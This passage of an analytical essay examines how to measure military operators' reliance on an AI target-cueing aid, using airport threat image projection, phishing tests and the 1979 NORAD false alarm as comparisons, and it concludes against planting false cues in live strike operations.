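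Some alerts deserve little attention. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it and measured an *area under the curve* of 0.63. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rate the patient with sepsis as the higher risk 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Doctors who came to ignore most of its alerts might have been responding sensibly, in which case the remedy would be a better model.

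### Feedback and understanding

People can learn to tell good advice from bad only if they find out whether the advice was right. A signaler who lets the software hold the wrong train can see the delay on his screen. A doctor who removes a growth can learn from the laboratory whether it was an adenoma, but she gets no report on a growth she overlooked. Hale may get less feedback than either of them, because she may never learn what a vehicle was.

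In breast screening, later outcomes can fill part of this gap. Sánchez summarizes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read with or without AI support. With AI support, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their workload fell by 44 percent. The researchers then counted cancers that appeared before the next screening, some of which readers could have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so readers did not appear to miss more cancers when their workload was reduced. Randomization makes the trial strong evidence about the screening system, but the trial does not show how individual readers' reliance changed over time.

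Feedback may not be enough if people use it badly. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* cites research in which chess players who improved used AI feedback differently from those who stagnated. But the players chose how to use the feedback, so the more capable or motivated ones may simply have chosen better.

General knowledge of AI doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice either. Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The signalers may have learned something from years of watching one system on one stretch of track that a general course cannot teach.

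Hale's program could test feedback with little extra work once analysts were rechecking old cues. It could tell a random half of the crews which cues had been wrong, much as airport screeners learn whether they caught a test image. Those crews could no longer be used to study an undisclosed first failure, but comparing them with the other crews in a simulator would show whether they caught more wrong cues or just rejected more cues, right or wrong.

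## Whether false cues can be inserted into live military operations

Evaluators could insert a deliberately wrong cue, called an *injected false cue*, into Sergeant Hale's live work and record whether she accepts it. They would know the right answer in advance and could choose the day the cue arrived. Injected cues would also enlarge the sample. Twelve operators using Hale's aid receive about 22 wrong cues in 90 days. Adding one false cue for every hundred real ones would supply another 216, shrinking the margin of error around a 50 percent wrong-cue acceptance rate from about 21 percentage points to 7.

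Airports and many large organizations routinely test their staff this way. A screener who misses a fictional gun, or an employee who clicks on a fake phishing link, harms nobody, but a false cue that Hale accepts would go to the officers who decide on strikes.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns and knives, which almost never appear. *Threat image projection* (TIP) inserts fictional ones into the images. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which predates the airport systems, to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

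The software picks a threat from a library of X-ray images and merges it with the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, she inspects the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If she doesn't respond to a fictional threat within a set time, she sees a message that she missed it, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005). Her score is the share of fictional threats she detected.

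For TIP, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version in force in January 2020, prohibited any sign that a projection was coming. It also required each screener to log in under a unique identifier and limited control of the system to authorized people. It required a message when a projection visibly failed, so the regulators evidently expected some failures.

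The best evidence on whether TIP scores measure screeners' performance comes from one European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They calculated the scores' *reliability*, the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. A reliability of 0.9, the ideal for decisions about individuals, took 357 threats per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last.

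The requirement grew because screeners' scores rose toward the maximum, which left little difference between screeners to measure. Screeners may have become more skilled or begun to recognize the images.

Auditors at the same airport also tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 percent of these in 1,184 tests. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the item. TIP scores therefore predict performance against realistic threats but overstate it, since screeners detected a larger share of the fictional threats than of the smuggled ones.

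Part of the reason may be that some fictional threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images. They judged that 34 percent contained a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for images of loose items in a tray and 8 percent for images of bags. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats. An operator could likewise learn to spot planted tankers by their shadows, and her score would then not measure how she handles the aid's real errors.

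If one false cue accompanied every hundred real ones, Hale would receive 18 false cues in a deployment. If operators differ from one another as much as the screeners did in the first half-year, her score would have a reliability of only about 0.3 by the formula that Buser and colleagues tested. That is too low to judge Hale individually, but evaluators could use the results to follow a large group of operators.

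TIP is safe mainly because, if the software failed to disclose that a bomb was fictional, staff would only search a harmless bag. If Hale's software failed to disclose that a missile launcher was fictional, someone might attack whatever was really there.

### How planted errors change what they measure

Another purpose of TIP is to make threats less rare, because people miss rare targets more often. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an early experiment in which misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

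The pattern also appears in simulated video surveillance. Participants failed to detect threats correctly about 45 percent of the time when two threats appeared in two hours, compared with 25 percent when threats were more frequent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*.

When targets are rare, people seem to become less willing to report them, but their ability to tell targets from other things changes little. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift toward answering "absent" when targets were rare, but no significant change in discrimination. The shift was larger in studies where people learned after each decision whether they were right. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts,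 so the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

For an operator like Hale, the rare target is a wrong cue. Suppose an aid errs on 0.2 percent of cues and evaluators add false cues equal to 1 percent of the total. In 1,000 cues, the operator sees two of the aid's own errors and ten planted ones, which makes wrong cues six times as common as they would otherwise be. She may well become more willing to reject cues. The evaluators would then be measuring how operators behave with an aid that fails six times as often as the real one, and would underestimate how often units without planted cues accept wrong ones.

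If the operator treated every planted error as real, her best checking time under the formula given earlier would rise by 1.8 minutes per cue, or 36 minutes a day. The extra checking might make her safer, but the evaluators would no longer be measuring the reliance they set out to study.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of planted targets. In one experiment, students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10 percent of which contained a T. Mixing in 50 more displays, each with a T and followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary ones. In another experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os.

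Letters on a screen are much simpler than drone video, but the result suggests that operators shown planted tankers would learn to notice tankers. They might be just as likely as before to accept a school bus marked as a launcher. Evaluators who planted only one kind of error could see steady improvement while operators kept missing the aid's other errors.

Planting fewer errors reduces this distortion. One false cue per operator in a 90-day deployment would raise the aid's error rate from 0.2 percent to about 0.26 percent. One cue is too few to score individual operators, but it is enough for the randomly timed first failure described earlier, which needs only one result from each operator. Evaluators could also measure the distortion by giving some crews one false cue and others 18, then comparing their results on the same simulator test.

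### Simulated phishing in organizations

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate messages that criminals use to steal passwords. An employee who clicks the link usually reaches a page explaining the mistake. Like injected cues, these programs test people during ordinary work, without notice, for months or years.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analyzed 17 such campaigns at a US research university between 2016 and 2020. The 19,341 participating faculty and staff received 192,840 fake emails and clicked on 12.5 percent of them. Of those who clicked on one email, 20 percent clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9 percent of those who had not clicked.

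Most of the gap reflected lasting differences in how likely employees were to click, rather than a habit formed by clicking. After adjusting for these differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking once and seeing the explanatory page that followed raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points on average. The effect was larger when the next email used similar tricks, and some designs of the explanatory page largely removed it. Because the fake emails had no consequences, employees who clicked may have learned that clicking was harmless.

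A larger company had a similar result. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees for 15 months. Optional training after a failed test did not make them more resistant to phishing and appeared to make them more susceptible. One possible reason the researchers give is that employees felt a false sense of security about the company's IT. If Hale's software caught every planted cue she accepted, she could similarly come to believe it would catch her other mistakes.

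The company's tests did not seem to tire employees, who kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15 months. Their reports exposed hundreds of real phishing campaigns that nobody had seen before.

To keep colleagues from warning each other, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) randomly divided employees into 30 groups, varied the time of each email, and never sent anyone the same message twice. A five-person drone crew working in one room is harder to separate, so the staged-failure design gives the false cue to the whole crew in one shift.

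### Synthetic tracks and the 1979 alarm

Militaries can already put false targets on the consoles that crews use in combat. The US Navy's Battle Force Tactical Training system, for example, can send a ship's consoles *synthetic tracks*, which are simulated aircraft, ships and missiles, so that the crew can practice together at sea. But sailors normally know that a drill is under way, and they take precautions against firing real weapons. This training therefore doesn't show that a crew could safely receive false targets without warning during a mission.

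Even an announced drill can go wrong. During a NATO exercise in October 1992, the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga fired two live missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, killing five sailors. Officers had intended a simulated launch, but the missile crew believed the order was real.

The best-known case of data from a test scenario entering a live warning system by mistake occurred on November 9, 1979, at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Displays there, at the Pentagon, and at the headquarters of the US nuclear bomber and missile force falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. NORAD later moved such testing to a separate facility.

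Another alarm followed in June 1980, this time involving test messages that were supposed to be on the live system. NORAD continually sent messages reporting zero missiles to check its communication lines. A faulty computer chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and displays showed incoming missiles.

In both cases, officers recovered because they could check sensors the error had not affected. An evaluator planning to insert false cues into live operations would need the same protection at every point those cues could reach. If the officers above Hale saw only the aid's mark and her acceptance of it, they would have no independent way to find out that the launcher was fictional.

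### The chance that a false cue escapes

Suppose the software holds each planted cue that an operator accepts and tells her it was false before anyone else receives it. Evaluators plant 10,000 cues, operators accept 30 percent, and this recall mechanism fails once in 1,000 times. The expected number of accepted false cues that nobody corrects is

10,000 · 0.30 · 0.001 = 3

The chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 95 percent, before counting any that later reviewers might stop. If the officers who decide on strikes stopped nine in ten, there would still be about one wrongful attack for every 33,000 planted cues.

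Smaller studies carry less risk. The staged-failure study described earlier involved 270 operators, each receiving one false cue, and about 108 of them would accept it. The same recall mechanism would have about a 10 percent chance of missing at least one of those accepted cues.

A better mechanism would help, but evaluators would struggle to show that it was good enough. To allow an average of only one escape per hundred programs of 10,000 injections each, the mechanism could fail only once in 300,000 recalls. Evaluators would need about 900,000 recalls without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence.

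The calculation also assumes that failures occur separately. A faulty software update could release many false cues at once, and a lost data link could prevent the recall message from arriving. Software cannot recall a warning that Hale has shouted across the room or given over the radio. The software would have to recall the cue before she had reason to warn anyone, which may be impossible when a launcher appears to threaten nearby troops.

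### Weighing the benefits and the dangers

Supporters of live injection can point to the errors it might prevent. At one planted cue per hundred real ones, 10,000 injections would accompany a million real cues. An aid with a 0.2 percent error rate would get 2,000 of the real cues wrong, and operators who accepted 30 percent of those would miss 600 errors. If the injections lowered the acceptance rate by one percentage point, operators would catch 20 more real errors, compared with three false cues that escaped.

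This argument is reasonable if the only alternative is to do nothing. But a simulator session with planted errors might make operators just as careful, without the risk that someone acts on a false cue in a real operation. The case for live injection then depends on how much it adds to simulator training, which nobody has measured for a military aid. The phishing results also make it unsafe to assume that operators who fail a test will do better afterward. Deliberately creating an error that kills someone is also morally different from failing to prevent an aid's error.

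A stronger reason to insert false cues into live operations is that operators may check more carefully in a simulator than at work. If this gap grew between day 10 and day 80, simulator scores would hide the decline in checking that evaluators wanted to find.

If twelve operators shared 216 planted cues over 90 days and spent three minutes on each, they would lose only about eleven hours in total. The danger is that an operator could be studying a fictional launcher while a real one moved into position. The software could avoid planting cues during busy periods, but the evaluators would then measure reliance only when operators had the most time to check.

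Operators who know that false cues are being planted might also dismiss a strange but correct cue as a test. Buser and colleagues warn of a related problem, that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is harmless once the system indicates that it contains no fictional threat. Airports can correct that assumption by smuggling real items through the checkpoint, but a military unit has no equally safe way to do so with strike targets.

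An enemy could also exploit the injection system. A hacker would want to control the software that places a fictional launcher on Hale's screen. Even without access, an enemy who knew that operators expected tests could disguise a real attack as a test. An enemy who stole the library of false cues could also learn which mistakes the evaluators thought the aid was likely to make.

### Consent, research rules and command authority

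Evaluators' reasons for planting false cues largely determine whether US rules on human subjects research apply. The Pentagon's version of these rules, 32 CFR Part 219, defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge.

If Hale's program plants false cues only to decide whether her unit needs retraining, it is probably testing its own system. Planting the same cues to learn how operators in general become complacent is research, which normally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that examines the risks to participants.

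Many projects would have both purposes, and calling one a test does not determine whether the rules for research on people apply. DoD Instruction 3216.02 sets out the Pentagon's requirements for such research. Its 2011 version excluded activities performed solely for operational testing, so a test that was also meant to produce general findings would not have qualified for the exclusion. Part 219 also excludes authorized operational activities in support of defense missions, but that exclusion fits the mission itself better than an experiment attached to it. A program should obtain a written decision from its human research protection office before it inserts the first false cue.

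If the project is research, the evaluators will probably need the operators' consent. Review boards can waive consent for some low-risk studies that would be impracticable without a waiver. But 10 U.S.C. 980 prohibits the Pentagon, with narrow exceptions, from funding research on a person as an "experimental subject" without advance consent. An operator who is given a false cue so that researchers can observe its effect would very likely be such a subject.

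Before deployment, operators could consent to receiving false cues at unannounced times, much as airport screeners know that TIP is running. Knowing about the tests would probably make them somewhat more alert, so their results would understate the miss rate among operators who expected no tests.

Getting free consent within a military unit is difficult. Instruction 3216.02 prohibits superiors from influencing subordinates' decisions about taking part in research and from attending recruitment sessions. In a crew of five, however, everyone may know who refused. Evaluators could let people decline privately and give them extra simulator sessions instead, so that their absence from the live study would not be obvious.

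The research rules are also written to protect the people being studied. The driver of a relief agency's tanker is not a research subject and has not consented to any risk, so a study could satisfy every consent requirement and still endanger the driver.

The commander responsible for the operation bears that risk and must be able to refuse or stop the false cues. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI requires test plans to define clearly which data are real and which are synthetic. On a live mission, someone in the command post would need to know whether each cue was real as it arrived, and have the power to cancel any false one. But the more people know which cues are false, the less the test can show about how those people would otherwise respond.

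### Alternatives to live injection

Evaluators can get much of the same information by other means.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed missions | Whether operators catch errors in real scenes with known answers | Operators may recognize the scene and know that nothing is at stake |
| Simulator sessions during deployment | How performance changes from month to month | Operators know they are being tested |
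| Exercises | How a false cue passes through a crew and the officers above it | They are infrequent, and crews may be unusually alert |
| Silent parallel running | Where an aid errs, and what operators decide without it | Operators cannot rely on output they do not see |
| Withheld correct cues | Whether operators search for targets the aid has not marked | A real threat may go unnoticed |

Replayed missions come closest to Hale's ordinary work. She could spend half an hour at her own console, with its outgoing connection unplugged, reviewing video from another unit's deployment. Evaluators would recheck the cues beforehand and could alter a few. She is less likely to recognize a scene in another unit's video. It is also much easier to verify that a connection is unplugged than that a recall mechanism will work every time.

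Exercises are better for studying the people who receive a cue from her. On a training range, the organizers decide where every vehicle goes, so they know which cues are correct. They can plant a false launcher without telling anyone in the crew and track the crew's response up to the order to fire. The Muavenet deaths show why they should do this only with unloaded weapons.

Silent parallel running cannot measure reliance by itself, but it can make natural errors much faster to find. Suppose a second aid, built separately, reviews the same 21,600 cues without showing its answers to the operators. If it disagrees with the operators' aid on 2 percent of them, analysts need to recheck only 432 cues, which takes about 22 hours instead of the 1,080 needed to recheck them all. If those 432 include 18 of the 22 wrong cues, evaluators can see how operators handled most of the aid's real errors without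 planting any. This would still miss errors that both aids made, which may also be the hardest for people to catch.

Withholding a correct cue tests a different behavior. The software hides the mark on a real launcher and records whether the operator finds the launcher herself. This creates no false target, but the operator loses a real warning, and even a 30-second delay could be too long if the launcher is about to fire. The test would be safer if a second operator still saw every mark and could act on it immediately.

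### Where live insertion is defensible

Inserting false cues into live operations is easiest to defend where accepting one leads only to another check. An aid that flags suspicious cargo at a base gate could show a fictional weapon, as TIP does, because if the software fails to withdraw the image, the worst likely result is an unnecessary search. Fake phishing emails on military networks are acceptable for similar reasons. So are planted errors in a backlog of recorded video or documents, provided that nobody uses the results until the software has removed the errors.

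An aid may be suitable for testing with false cues in one job but not in another. If Hale used hers to count road traffic, evaluators could add a few fictional vehicles and subtract them from the total afterward, provided they kept the count separate from any system that supports strikes. But they would learn little about how she relies on the aid in strike work, because she has good reason to check a traffic count less.

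Cues that send out patrols or redirect drones fall between these cases. A wasted drone flight may be tolerable on a quiet day, but a patrol sent to look for a launcher that doesn't exist could drive over a mine, so evaluators should not plant cues that could send people out.

Withholding cues is defensible for tasks such as mapping or reviewing old footage, where a delay does little harm. On a live watch, withholding cues requires the second operator, and no unit should withhold warnings of incoming missiles.

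Evaluators should not plant undisclosed false cues in live strike, air defense or missile warning operations. The harm from a single cue that escaped recall would be too great, and evaluators cannot realistically show that the recall mechanism is reliable enough. They can instead give Hale's crew the tanker in a disconnected replay on a randomly chosen day, test the officers above her in exercises, and search her live work for errors the aid made on its own.
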